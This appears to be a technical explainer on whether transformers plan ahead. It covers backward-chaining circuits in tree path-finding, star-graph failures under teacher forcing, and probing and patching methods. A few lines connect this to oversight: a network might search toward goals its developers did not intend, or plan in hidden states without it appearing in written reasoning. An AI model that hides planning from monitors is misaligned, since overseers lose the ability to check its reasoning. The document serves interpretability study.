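# Lookahead in transformers on planning and graph-search tasks

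## What lookahead means and how it is tested

Lookahead means working out the consequences of later steps before choosing the next one. A chess player looks ahead when she gives up her queen because she sees that checkmate follows two moves later. Capturing any undefended piece doesn't require lookahead, even when the capture is the best move. Researchers study whether transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, look ahead too. A transformer produces its output piece by piece, and a correct first step on a long route does not by itself show whether the network had already worked out the rest. Researchers call it latent planning when the network works out the later steps without writing out any intermediate ones.

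Lookahead also means the number of steps one must examine to choose correctly in a given problem. A model's planning horizon is the number of steps ahead that its internal computation reaches. When a problem requires more lookahead than the model's planning horizon, the model must guess or use a rule that doesn't depend on the later steps.

### Layers and the forward pass

A transformer works on tokens: words, fragments of words or, in small experiments on graphs, the names of single nodes. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that a layer holds at one token position is a hidden state. In the standard design, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, each layer adds two contributions to what was there before:

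new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Several attention heads run in parallel to produce the attention output. Each head computes a weight for every pair of positions and copies information from the heavily weighted positions to the position it is updating. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, yields one next token. Language models are trained by next-token prediction, which adjusts the network to give each token of a text a high score given the tokens before it.

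The number of layers limits how long a chain of reasoning fits into one forward pass. Suppose a model must find the node that leads to the goal, and then use that result to find the node that leads to that one. All heads in a layer read the output of the layer below and cannot use each other's results, so the second lookup must happen in a later layer. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, observed this in a six-layer network they had trained to find paths in trees. The first layer joined the two ends of each edge, and each later layer could move one edge up the tree, so the final position covered at most five edges, or L − 1 for a network of L layers. This figure describes one mechanism in one trained network and is not a proven limit for transformers in general. The same network could reach somewhat further by building several sections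 of the path in parallel.

A model can also avoid the limit by writing out intermediate steps. In a chain of thought, each written token starts a new forward pass that can build on the tokens already there. People who monitor written reasoning therefore want to know how much a model can do without it.

### The path-finding task

Most experiments on lookahead in small transformers use some version of one task. The prompt lists the edges of a graph, then names a goal and a start, and the model must output the next node on a path from start to goal. Here is a graph with seven nodes:

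S→A, S→B, A→C, A→D, C→D, B→E, E→G. Goal: G. Start: S.

From S, the next node can only be A or B. A has two onward edges and B has one, so a rule that favors keeping options open would pick A. Looking one step past each candidate does not settle the choice, because A leads to C and D, B leads to E, and none of these is the goal. Within two steps, the reachable set of A (all the nodes one can get to from it) is still C and D, while the reachable set of B is E and the goal, G. B is therefore the correct choice, and since no edge leads back from A, choosing A would make the goal unreachable. Counted from S, the correct decision takes three steps of lookahead.

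The search can also start at G and work backward, which is called backward chaining. The only edge into G comes from E, and the only edge into E comes from B, which is a neighbour of S. Backward chaining therefore never has to choose between edges on this graph, but each step still depends on the one before it, and a longer path requires more steps.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first move. After B, every remaining node has exactly one successor, so a model can finish the path by copying from the edge list. A model that guesses at the fork can therefore still score well on most of the tokens. This imbalance is extreme in star graphs, where several arms of equal length leave one start node.

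### Search, shortcuts and stored distances

A model that answers B may have found the answer by search, a procedure that follows possible steps through the graph in the prompt. This procedure does not depend on the particular graph, so it also works on new ones.

The model may instead have learned a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training data without the steps the model appears to follow. One such rule is to take the neighbour with more onward edges. This rule fails on the graph above, but if the training goals are random nodes, the side of a graph with more branches will tend to contain the goal, so training will reward the rule. The order of the edge list can also reveal the answer, which is why Brinkmann and colleagues shuffled theirs.

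If every training example comes from the same graph, a model can learn how far each node is from every other node and store those distances in its weights. When asked for the next step towards G, it compares the neighbours' distances and picks B, which is two steps from G, over A, which has no route to G. The answer is correct even if the route is long, but the model learned the distances during training and only looks them up when it chooses.

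| Explanation | New graph of the usual kind | Longer paths | A telling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Correct | Correct until the steps no longer fit into one forward pass | Add layers and see whether the breaking point moves |
| Shortcut | Correct as often as the training pattern holds | Depends on the pattern more than on the length | Reverse the pattern: even short paths go wrong |
| Stored distances | Wrong, for lack of stored values | Correct within the memorised graph | Delete an edge: the model still routes along it |

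A model's behaviour alone seldom shows whether it is searching the graph or using a shortcut. Either method can fail on large graphs, search because it needs more layers than the model has, and a shortcut because the pattern it relies on no longer holds. Large graphs may also contain node names or token positions that the model never saw in training. Success is ambiguous too, because test graphs usually come from the same generator as the training graphs and share their regularities. Models can also combine methods. Researchers therefore examine the model's internal computations.

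### Probes, activation patching and causal scrubbing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a given fact from a model's hidden states, without changing the model. For path finding, they might run the model on thousands of graphs, save the hidden state at the final position after the third layer, and label each vector with the node that comes two steps later on the correct path. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, adds a learned constant, and picks the label with the highest score. If the probe predicts E for the graph above, and that graph was not in its training data, the hidden state contains information about a step that the model has not yet output.

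Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, argues that a probe's score needs a comparison, because probes extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. One comparison is the control task, in which the same probe trains on randomly assigned labels that it can only memorise. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity, so a probe that scores 90 per cent on the real labels and 70 per cent on the random ones has a selectivity of 20 points. In path-finding tasks, the hidden states also contain the edges and the goal, so a sufficiently powerful probe could find the path itself, and its success would not show that the transformer had found it. Linear probes reduce that risk.

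Activation patching replaces part of a model's hidden states with those from another input, to see whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the internal values from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component with its saved value and checks whether the scores shift from Rome towards Paris. The experimenter then repeats this for each of the other components. The prompts share the same grammar and topic, so any shift points to the components that handle the landmark.

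The same experiment works on the seven-node graph. With the same edges, the next node is B when the goal is G and A when the goal is D. The experimenter copies a hidden state from the run with goal D into the run with goal G and measures the change in the logit of B minus the logit of A. Patching the goal token in the first layer will flip the answer, but this shows only that the model reads the goal. A flip is much stronger evidence of lookahead if it comes from patching a middle layer, where a searching model's state would by then represent an intermediate node such as E.

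Copying a state from the altered run into the intact one tests whether the original state was necessary for the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the intact state is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can give very different results. If the output needs two components together, restoring only one doesn't recover the answer. If either component is enough, damaging only one has no effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it plays no part. This kind of redundancy occurs in trained networks, where some heads take over when others fail. In one study that their guide cites, these heads compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

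Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis about how a model computes its answer. The method comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Its example is a network that receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second exceeds 3. The hypothesis is that one component checks the first number, another checks the second, and a third is irrelevant. Suppose the inputs are (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). Both 5 and 8 exceed 3, so if the hypothesis is right, the first component's output on one input can replace its output on the other. The irrelevant component can take its value from any input. The experimenter makes every swap that the hypothesis permits and checks whether the network still performs its task.

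Brinkmann and colleagues express the result as a share of performance recovered:

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L is the loss, a measure of error, for the scrubbed model, for uniform guessing and for the intact model. If these losses are 0.29, 2.0 and 0.1, the share is 0.9. On graphs, a hypothesis might be that a certain head finds the node two edges before the goal. If so, its output on the seven-node graph should be interchangeable with its output on any other graph where B is two edges before the goal. A high share is strong evidence for a hypothesis but does not rule out every alternative. Redwood Research concedes that the test checks whether a component groups inputs as the hypothesis predicts, and that some wrong hypotheses predict the same groups.

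### Decodable information and used information

A successful probe shows that information is decodable, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that hidden states can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a numerical example. The correct answer is 0 or 1, equally often, and the final hidden state equals the correct answer. The model gives class 0 a score of 0 and class 1 a score of the answer minus 2, which is −2 or −1, so it always chooses class 0. The model is therefore right half the time, even though a probe on the hidden state would be right every time.

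Amnesic probing is one way to test whether a model uses the information a probe has found. Researchers remove the component along the probe's direction from each hidden state and check whether the model gets worse at its task. Belinkov reports that when Elazar and colleagues did this to a language model, removing properties that probes could decode very well did not necessarily hurt its performance much. Unchanged performance doesn't prove that the model ignores the removed information, however, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Convincing evidence of lookahead therefore requires both that a probe can decode a later step and that intervening on the representation of that step changes the model's next choice.

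### Early evidence from Sokoban and chess

The graph experiments are part of a broader effort to learn whether training can produce a network that contains a search procedure nobody programmed. Part of the interest came from AI safety researchers, who worried that such a network might direct its search at goals its developers did not intend. Games were a convenient place to look for learned search because programmers have long written search algorithms for them by hand and know what those algorithms consist of.

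In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can ruin a level. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in simulator. They counted its behaviour as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on them. Small linear probes on its hidden states could predict, for each square, the direction in which the network would later push a box, far better than probes that saw only the raw board. The researchers could also steer the network into carrying out a different plan by writing that plan into its hidden states.

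In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced such plans in a network of the same design to particular channels of the hidden state, and found weights that extend a path forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Wiping the stored values of 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the share of solved levels by 41.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 channels that hold no paths. This is among the most complete evidence for internal search, but the network is not a transformer. It runs its three layers three times per move and carries its hidden state to the next move, so its plans can grow over time in a way that a single forward pass does not allow.

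*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a chess transformer, the 15-layer network that proposes moves for the engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's external search. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token. On difficult puzzles that the network solved, a probe predicted the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent for a probe on a copy with random weights. Patching the activations in layer 10 at the square where that second move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of the unrelated squares lowered the log-odds by 0.55.

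The result holds for positions that the researchers selected because a weaker network failed on them, and it concerns a single line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found information in the same network about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found signs that the network evaluates several lines, though both findings varied greatly between positions.

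In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) then examined puzzles that Leela gets wrong. In 8,648 of them, the correct move ranked first in some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Probing and patching gave much the same evidence of lookahead as on the solved puzzles, but the late layers favoured safer moves, often over a winning sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network against that preference, it chose the correct move in 71.7 per cent of these cases.

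## A small transformer that searches trees backward from the goal

The six-layer path-finding network of Brinkmann and colleagues is the most completely explained case of lookahead in a transformer. Each training example is a tree with 16 numbered nodes, each with at most two children. The prompt lists the 15 edges in random order, then the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), and then the root. The network must output every node on the path from the root to the goal. The numbers are arbitrary, so node 7 may be the root of one tree and a leaf of another.

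The network has one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 trees and report that it found the right path in 99.7 per cent of 15,000 unseen trees. There are too many possible trees for memorisation to explain this score.

The work grew out of a hackathon. In *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) trained one network on trees and another on graphs in which every node can reach every other. In both networks, the early attention heads appeared to step back from the goal one edge at a time. The evidence was attention patterns on example graphs and some activation patching. The team said they were confused by the last two layers. The 2024 paper focuses on trees and also gives an account of those layers.

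### Why the path is easier to find from the goal

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, reran the tree experiment from the original code. They give this example:

11→7, 8→2, 12→3, 11→15, 6→14, 4→8, 10→12, 15→6, 2→5, 4→13, 12→0, 6→1, 8→11, 5→9, 13→10. Goal: 9. Root: 4.

The path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9. Going down from the root, the network must choose between 8 and 13 at node 4, and between 2 and 11 at node 8, and nothing near either fork shows which branch leads to the goal. Going up from the goal avoids these choices because every node has exactly one parent.

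Maltoni and Ferrara measured how much the direction matters. They trained a network with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs to write paths from root to leaf. After 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, it got 54 per cent of the validation paths right. The same kind of network, trained to write the paths from leaf to root, reached 99.7 per cent after two epochs. In that order, each token requires only a single lookup, to find the parent of the previous node.

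Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can be trained to look up a node's parent. Their network represents each edge by two vectors, one for the parent and one for the child. It learns a matrix that compares the current node with the child end of every edge and returns a large score α for a match and 0 otherwise. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so the matching edge gets e^α times the weight of any other edge. With 15 edges and α = 10, the match receives more than 99.9 per cent of the total weight, and the head copies that edge's parent.

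The same one-layer design can also give the path from root to goal, but only if it first writes out the path from goal to root and then reverses it. This requires a second head that detects the root and switches from the first stage to the second. Brinkmann and colleagues' network cannot write anything before its answer, so it has to complete the lookups in its layers before it outputs the first node.

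### The climb, layer by layer

The head in the first layer copies the first token of each edge into the position of the second, so the position that held only the child 9 now holds the whole edge 5→9. It also copies the goal into the last position of the prompt, which holds the root.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do the climbing deduction heads. A deduction head takes the node that the previous layer brought to the last position, attends to the edge that ends in this node, and copies the edge's starting node back to the last position. On the example tree, the layers proceed as follows:

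| Layer | Where the head attends from the last position | Node it copies there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal token | 9 |
| 2 | 5→9 | 5 |
| 3 | 2→5 | 2 |
| 4 | 8→2 | 8 |
| 5 | 4→8 | 4 |

The climb has now reached the root, and the correct next step is node 8, just below it. Because the root is only four edges from the goal here, the head in layer 6 doesn't act as a deduction head. If the root were one edge further away, layer 6 would make the fifth and last possible climb, which is why the limit is L − 1 edges for L layers.

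After the network outputs 8, 8 becomes the last token and the climb starts again from 9, with one fewer edge to cover. The network therefore recomputes the route for every token instead of making a plan once and reading it out.

Brinkmann and colleagues do not fully explain how the network detects when it has climbed far enough. Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that the MLPs check for this, because positions that had finished their climb attended to themselves in the next layer, but nobody has confirmed their suspicion.

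Deduction heads do the reverse of induction heads, which researchers had already found in language models. When a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and copies it. A deduction head starts from B and copies A. This takes at least two layers, because the position of B must first receive information about A.

Before this circuit was found, NicholasKees and janus (2022) gave a reason in *Searching for Search* to doubt that transformers would learn anything like it. A transformer's layers do not share weights, so a transformer that applies the same operation five times in sequence has to learn it five times. They expected training to disfavor repetitive algorithms for this reason. The tree network learned the repeated operation anyway, though it had no other task competing for its layers.

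### Evidence for the climb

Brinkmann and colleagues confirmed the first step with a linear probe, trained on 8,000 examples to identify an edge from the hidden state at the edge's second token. They scored it by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect probe. The score rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. At the edge's first token it reached only 0.19, as expected, because that position can't attend to the second token. A second probe, for identifying the goal at the path positions, scored 0.03 before the first layer and 1.00 after it.

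Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climb with causal scrubbing. They hypothesised that the head in each layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, so in the example, layer 3 should write node 2. They swapped each head's output between trees for which the hypothesis predicts the same node, and recovered close to 100 per cent of the network's performance on paths of up to five edges.

On longer paths, the swaps still did little harm in the first four layers. In layers 5 and 6, they made the network confidently give wrong answers, so these two heads must do something else when the goal is far away.

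The earlier patching experiments are consistent with this account. Sheshadri and colleagues patched hidden states between runs on the same tree with different goals. Replacing the state at the goal token had a large effect before the first layer but little effect afterwards, once the first head had copied the goal elsewhere. Replacing states at the position where the network had to choose a branch also had a large effect. When they changed a single edge of the tree instead of the goal, patching the state at that edge's position strongly changed the output.

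Brinkmann and colleagues also inspected the weights directly. In the first layer, the weights that compare token positions favour the links described above, from the second token of each edge to the first and from later positions to the goal. In the second layer, the weights match the goal with edges that end in it. They could not extend this analysis to later layers, because the heads there also receive input through MLPs. The account of layers 3 to 6 therefore depends mainly on the swaps, which show what information each head's output carries but not how the weights produce it.

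Even so, the evidence for short paths meets a higher standard in one respect than the evidence from the chess and Sokoban studies. The hypothesis specifies which node each layer contributes, and the experiment replaces any other information about the tree that the layer's head might have carried.

### Paths longer than five edges

A tree with 16 nodes can contain a path of up to 15 edges. Here is one of Brinkmann and colleagues' examples, with nine edges between root and goal:

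10→11, 12→10, 6→12, 3→2, 0→6, 4→3, 15→0, 14→4, 13→15, 8→14, 5→13, 7→8, 1→5, 9→7, 9→1. Goal: 11. Root: 9.

The root has two children, 7 and 1. Five steps up from the goal lead to nodes 10, 12, 6, 0 and 15. Node 15 is still four edges below the root, so these steps don't show whether the path to the goal goes through 7 or 1.

The network extends its range by climbing from other nodes at the same time as it climbs from the goal. It does this at token positions whose original content it no longer needs, such as the commas between edges, or the first token of an edge after the head has copied it to the second. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens and compare them to working memory. In the first layer, each register token receives some node of the tree, and the deduction heads then climb from that node as they do from the goal.

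Suppose that one spare position starts at node 6 and another at node 13. After layer 4, each position has made three climbs:

- last position: 11, 10, 12, 6
- first spare position: 6, 0, 15, 13
- second spare position: 13, 5, 1, 9

The first two partial paths share node 6, and the last two share node 13. Layers 5 and 6 can copy the stored partial paths to the last position and join them at these shared nodes. The joined path covers all nine edges and shows that the first step from the root is to node 1.

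The starting nodes rarely line up this well, because the network picks them before the goal appears in the prompt. Over 1,000 trees, Brinkmann and colleagues found that each spare position usually starts from a particular node, which follows from the weights that match positions with node names. Position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, but switches to another node if 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list. Since the trees are numbered at random, these nodes amount to a random sample of starting points, and many of the resulting partial paths will not help with the question that follows.

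A probe trained to reconstruct the partial paths from the hidden states at the spare positions after layer 4 reached an F1 score of 92.82 per cent. The correct labels for this probe came from the network's attention patterns, which showed which nodes each position had copied. The score therefore shows only that the copied nodes are still decodable.

Patching provides evidence that the network uses the states at the spare positions. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced these states with states from other trees, also after layer 4, and measured how the network's preference for the correct child changed at forks, where it has to choose between two children. They repeated this ten times with 1,000 samples each. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and a minimal effect at five edges. Beyond that, it significantly reduced the preference for the correct child. This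 would be expected if the network uses the stored pieces only when the direct climb from the goal doesn't reach the fork.

The circuit that merges the pieces in the last two layers is still unknown, and Maltoni and Ferrara point out that neither the original analysis nor their own identifies it. In principle, merging can extend a network's reach much faster than climbing, because joining two known paths of equal length doubles the distance covered. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes networks that merge sets of reachable nodes in this way for every node of a general graph.

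*From Memories to Maps* (2025) reports a related arrangement in a transformer that learned to find rewards in tree-shaped mazes. The transformer's prompt contains memories of earlier moves, and a probe could decode from the hidden state at each memory token whether that token lay on the critical path to the reward. The probe's accuracy improved first for tokens at the two ends of the path and in later layers for those in between, which suggests that the network joins the path together across its memories. This evidence is weaker than the patching results for the tree network because it comes from decoding.

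In a forum summary of their work, *Finding Backward Chaining Circuits in Transformers*, Brinkmann and colleagues argue that spare positions loosen the limit that makes it useful for language models to write out their reasoning. A model could work on several parts of a plan in parallel in its hidden states and combine them in the last layers, without any of this appearing in the text.

### A fallback rule that ignores the goal

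Merging leaves some forks undecided. For these, the network has a third mechanism, which raises the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. Brinkmann and colleagues call it "one-step lookahead", but it is a shortcut that does not use the goal.

The heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to all edges except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the logit of its start node and lowers the logit of its end node. The logits of nodes already on the path also decrease.

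In the nine-edge example, the current node is 9, so the heads skip 9→7 and 9→1. If each remaining edge adds one point to the node it leaves and subtracts one from the node it enters, node 7 gains a point from 7→8 and node 1 gains a point from 1→5. Neither loses any, since the only edges leading into them are skipped. Node 8 gains a point from 8→14 and loses one from 7→8, so it ends up at zero, as does every other node in the middle of the tree. The leaves 11 and 2 end up at minus one. The rule therefore gives the two legal moves, 7 and 1, the same score, which is higher than any other node's. In trees with more branching, gains and losses balance less exactly, because a node with two children gains two points.

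The rule decides a fork only when one of the children is a leaf, which then gains nothing. This is common on very long paths. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes, and the other two are usually leaves attached directly to the path. In that case, every wrong turn leads to a leaf, and the rule avoids it. If the correct child is a leaf, it is the goal, and the climb finds it immediately. The rule therefore works well in exactly the trees where the climb falls furthest short, because such long paths leave few nodes for side branches.

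Probes for the current node's children had an F1 score of 0 after layer 4, 47.88 per cent after layer 5 and 98.20 per cent after layer 6. Probes for whether those children are leaves scored 95.76 per cent in the last layer. This timing agrees with the weights, where the rule appears in the last two layers.

Brinkmann and colleagues then repeated the causal scrubbing experiment, but left intact what the heads in layers 5 and 6 receive from the spare positions and from the ends of the edges. They swapped the rest as before. The network kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths, so climbing, merging and the fallback rule together seem to account for most of what it does. The experiment cannot show how much merging and the fallback rule each contribute, because it left the inputs to both in place.

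### How far the explanation reaches

Maltoni and Ferrara found three problems in the original set-up. The first is that the published code scores the network by counting correct tokens, although the paper describes counting completely correct paths. Counting tokens can hide guesses at the forks, but the difference turned out not to matter, as their own network got 99.9 per cent of whole paths right.

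The second problem is that the original network uses different tokens for a node depending on whether it starts or ends an edge. The network therefore does not have to infer a node's role, and Brinkmann and colleagues list this encoding among their limitations. Maltoni and Ferrara got their 99.9 per cent with a single token per node.

The third is a flaw in how the code generates trees. The paper describes them as a uniform random sample, but the code first creates the path to the goal and then attaches the remaining nodes in numerical order. As a result, any edge that starts at a node off the path leads from a lower number to a higher one, so an edge such as 8→2 reveals that node 8 is on the path. Maltoni and Ferrara removed the flaw, and the main findings held.

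They also tested the flaw's effect under a different kind of training, in which they cut one edge of each tree and asked a network only whether the root could still reach the leaf. It reached 80 to 90 per cent accuracy on the flawed trees but only 50 to 60 per cent on corrected ones, barely better than guessing, even though climbing would have solved the task. Writing the whole path gives a network easier steps to practise, because the last nodes are close to the goal and require only one or two climbs. Maltoni and Ferrara saw the network get these tokens and the shortest paths right first, then the longer paths over the next epochs.

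The most serious restriction is that Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled edge lists but analysed it only on lists that begin with the edges furthest from the root, like the nine-edge example above. Such lists make up a tiny share of all possible shuffles. The basic climb should not depend on the order of the edges, because the last position can attend to every edge, but the use of spare positions does. In a list that starts at the root, each edge comes after all the edges above it, so the network can climb from the end of every edge. According to the forum summary, it does so from all 15 positions at once. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed the same behaviour in 2023 and saw it disappear when they reversed the list. On an ordinary shuffled list, the network presumably combines the behaviours seen in these two orderings.

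According to the forum summary, the study covered essentially one network. Other networks trained the same way showed attention patterns that looked similar but were not identical. Having one head per layer probably also pushed the network towards a mechanism that is easy to interpret. A reader of the summary questioned whether larger models would work this way, because a network that climbs the tree in every layer devotes much of its capacity to a single task, and in a language model other tasks would compete for those layers. It is not known whether this competition would shorten the climb or only make it less reliable.

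### Whether climbing a tree counts as search

The network computes later steps before it chooses the first one, even on trees absent from its training data. On short paths, this fully qualifies as lookahead. It is less clear whether it also counts as search, because each node in a tree has at most one parent, so moving up from the goal never requires choosing between branches.

Sheshadri and colleagues define search or planning broadly, as any iterative procedure for deciding which action will achieve a goal, ideally one that can serve many different goals. The model's backward climb from the goal meets this definition. It also takes its target as an input, as NicholasKees and janus expect of general-purpose search, so the same heads find a different path when the goal token changes.

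But NicholasKees and janus also observe that the standard examples of search generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the results to narrow the set of candidates. The climb from the goal has only one candidate at each step and involves no evaluation. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) draws this contrast explicitly for star graphs, where tracing back from a leaf takes exactly as many steps as the path is long, whereas searching forward requires following all the branches in parallel or trying them one at a time.

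*Searching for Searching for Search*, a later forum post, shows why definitions do not settle whether the climb is search. It borrows a distinction between selection, which compares several options, and control, which follows a rule to a single option, as a thermostat does. The climb looks like control by that standard, but the post also counts working backward from a desired outcome as a form of search. Its final definition covers so many procedures that the author calls it useless for finding search in a network.

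The network's use of the spare positions is somewhat closer to selection, because it builds several partial paths and only those that connect to the goal's path help it. But each one is a correct piece of the tree, and the network never has to abandon one because it led nowhere. By contrast, when a backward chain runs into a wall in the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the network backs up and continues the plan in another direction.

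The tree circuit can reasonably be called search if "search" means following edges through a new graph until they connect start and goal. It is not evidence that a transformer can compare branches, because searching backward through a tree doesn't require it. The second hackathon network did need to compare branches, since several edges in its graphs can lead into the same node and a backward search has to keep track of more than one path. Its first three layers contained heads much like those of the tree network, but some edges also attended to the edges that follow them, as if the network were searching forward too. The network had four heads per layer, and when the team tried to analyze such models by hand, they found too many interacting components to follow.

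## Star graphs and the shortcut that next-token training teaches

A star graph is a tree that forks only at the start node, into arms of equal length. The goal is the last node of one arm. The backward climb that Brinkmann and colleagues found in their tree network would solve any star graph whose arms are short enough for the network's number of layers. Yet transformers trained only on star graphs of one size usually guess. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the task to expose this failure, which they attribute to the way language models learn.

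### One hard choice, then a single track

Researchers write G(d, l) for a star graph with d arms of l nodes each, counting the start node in every arm. This is a G(5, 4), with its edges shuffled as in the experiments:

17→66, 40→63, 50→34, 12→77, 40→3, 8→91, 29→50, 40→85, 77→5, 48→22, 40→12, 63→8, 85→17, 40→29, 3→48. Goal: 34. Start: 40.

The path is 40, 29, 50, 34. At node 40, the model must choose among 12, 63, 29, 85 and 3. Each of these has one onward edge, so the edges near the start don't show which node is right. The model has to follow the arms outward until one of them ends in 34, or work backward from 34 to 50 to 29. After 29, there are no more choices to make, because the only edge from 29 leads to 50 and the only edge from 50 leads to 34.

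Suppose a model has learned only the second rule, to write whatever node follows the last one. At the start it has five candidates and no way to tell them apart, so it picks one at random and follows that arm to the end. It finds the right path in one graph out of five. If we instead score each node separately and give the model the correct earlier nodes, it predicts a fifth of the first nodes and all of the later ones correctly, which is 73 per cent accuracy on this graph.

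### How teacher forcing uses up the training signal

In standard training, called teacher forcing, the model sees the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. This splits the example path into three exercises:

- from the graph, goal and start, predict 29
- from the same prompt and 29, predict 50
- from the same prompt, 29 and 50, predict 34

The training loss is the sum of −log p over the three answers, where p is the probability the model gives the correct node.

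Bachmann and Nagarajan begin with the last two exercises. The model can solve these without using the goal, by finding the revealed node in the edge list and copying the node after it, which an induction head can do. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but stopped tapping its hoof in response to involuntary cues from its coach. A single lookup is easy to learn, so the model soon gets these exercises right and they stop contributing to the loss. The model then can't use them to learn that 50 is the node before the goal and 29 the node before that.

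With this shortcut, the model can learn to plan only from the first step of the path. A model that guesses among five neighbours has a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61, on this token, and it can reduce the loss on new graphs only by getting a whole chain of backward lookups right. In a simplified example, each lookup copies the token k places before a given node in the edge list, and only one of ten possible values of k gives the node's predecessor. A chain of four lookups then has 10⁴ = 10,000 possible versions. If a single lookup is wrong, the chain ends at an arbitrary node, so getting the other three right does not reduce the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under assumptions of this kind, that learning time grows exponentially with the number of lookups. More data would not help, because the shortcut fits new examples just as well.

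Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Belief State Transformer*. They prove that once the model has perfected the cheat, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so a model that ignores even one bit does no better than chance. Parity is notoriously hard to learn by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

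This failure is different from the often-cited problem of errors accumulating as a model writes. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. But such a model predicts the right next token nearly every time, and a program that checks its steps and backtracks could correct the answer. On star graphs, the model never learns which first node is right, so checking its later steps does not recover a plan.

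### Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 star graphs of one size and tested it on new graphs of the same size. They drew the node names at random from 100 numbers. The models were a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained language model GPT-2 large, and the recurrent network Mamba. Even models that reproduced every training path scored only about 1/d on new graphs, so they must have memorised the first nodes of the training graphs. Training the models that needed less compute for up to 500 epochs did not change this.

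The models made their errors at the first node, as the argument predicts. Their accuracy there was about 1/d on graphs with d = 2, 3, 5 and 10 arms. To test for the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a randomly chosen neighbour of the start node and checked whether they continued along that arm. In the example above, a model given 85 would write 17 and then 66, although the goal is 34. The models followed the given arm nearly 100 per cent of the time, except on graphs with many arms, where training was difficult.

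They then had the models write the path in reverse, from the goal to the start. Even models trained from scratch learned this, so they can learn the individual backward lookups. But, as in trees, reversal makes the task easier without producing lookahead.

The most informative experiment replaced the revealed nodes with identical dummy tokens. The model had to predict 29, 50 and 34 from the graph, goal and start alone, so it could not use the cheat. In most settings, the models could not fit even the training data. The method worked in 5 of 15 experiments, according to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024). In a run with GPT-2 large on G(5, 5), accuracy rose first for the later nodes, which suggests that the model worked backward from the goal. The successful models learned lookahead, since they had to name the first node without seeing the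 rest of the path. Their success also supports the claim that the cheat had removed the training signal needed to learn it.

### Changes that let the same architecture succeed

Frydenlund reproduced the failure with a six-layer transformer and two million training graphs, then trained 11 networks for each variant of the set-up. When the first node was the only training target, none of the networks learned to predict it. The first node alone is therefore too little to learn from, and the cheat does not directly interfere with learning. Bachmann and Nagarajan ran the same experiment and interpret the result the same way.

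The way the prompt presents the graph also matters. This table gives the percentage of networks that learned to write the path from start to goal:

| Edge list | Goal and start | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edges shuffled | After the graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All edges shuffled | Before the graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each arm kept together | After the graph | 100 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
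| Each arm kept together | Before the graph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

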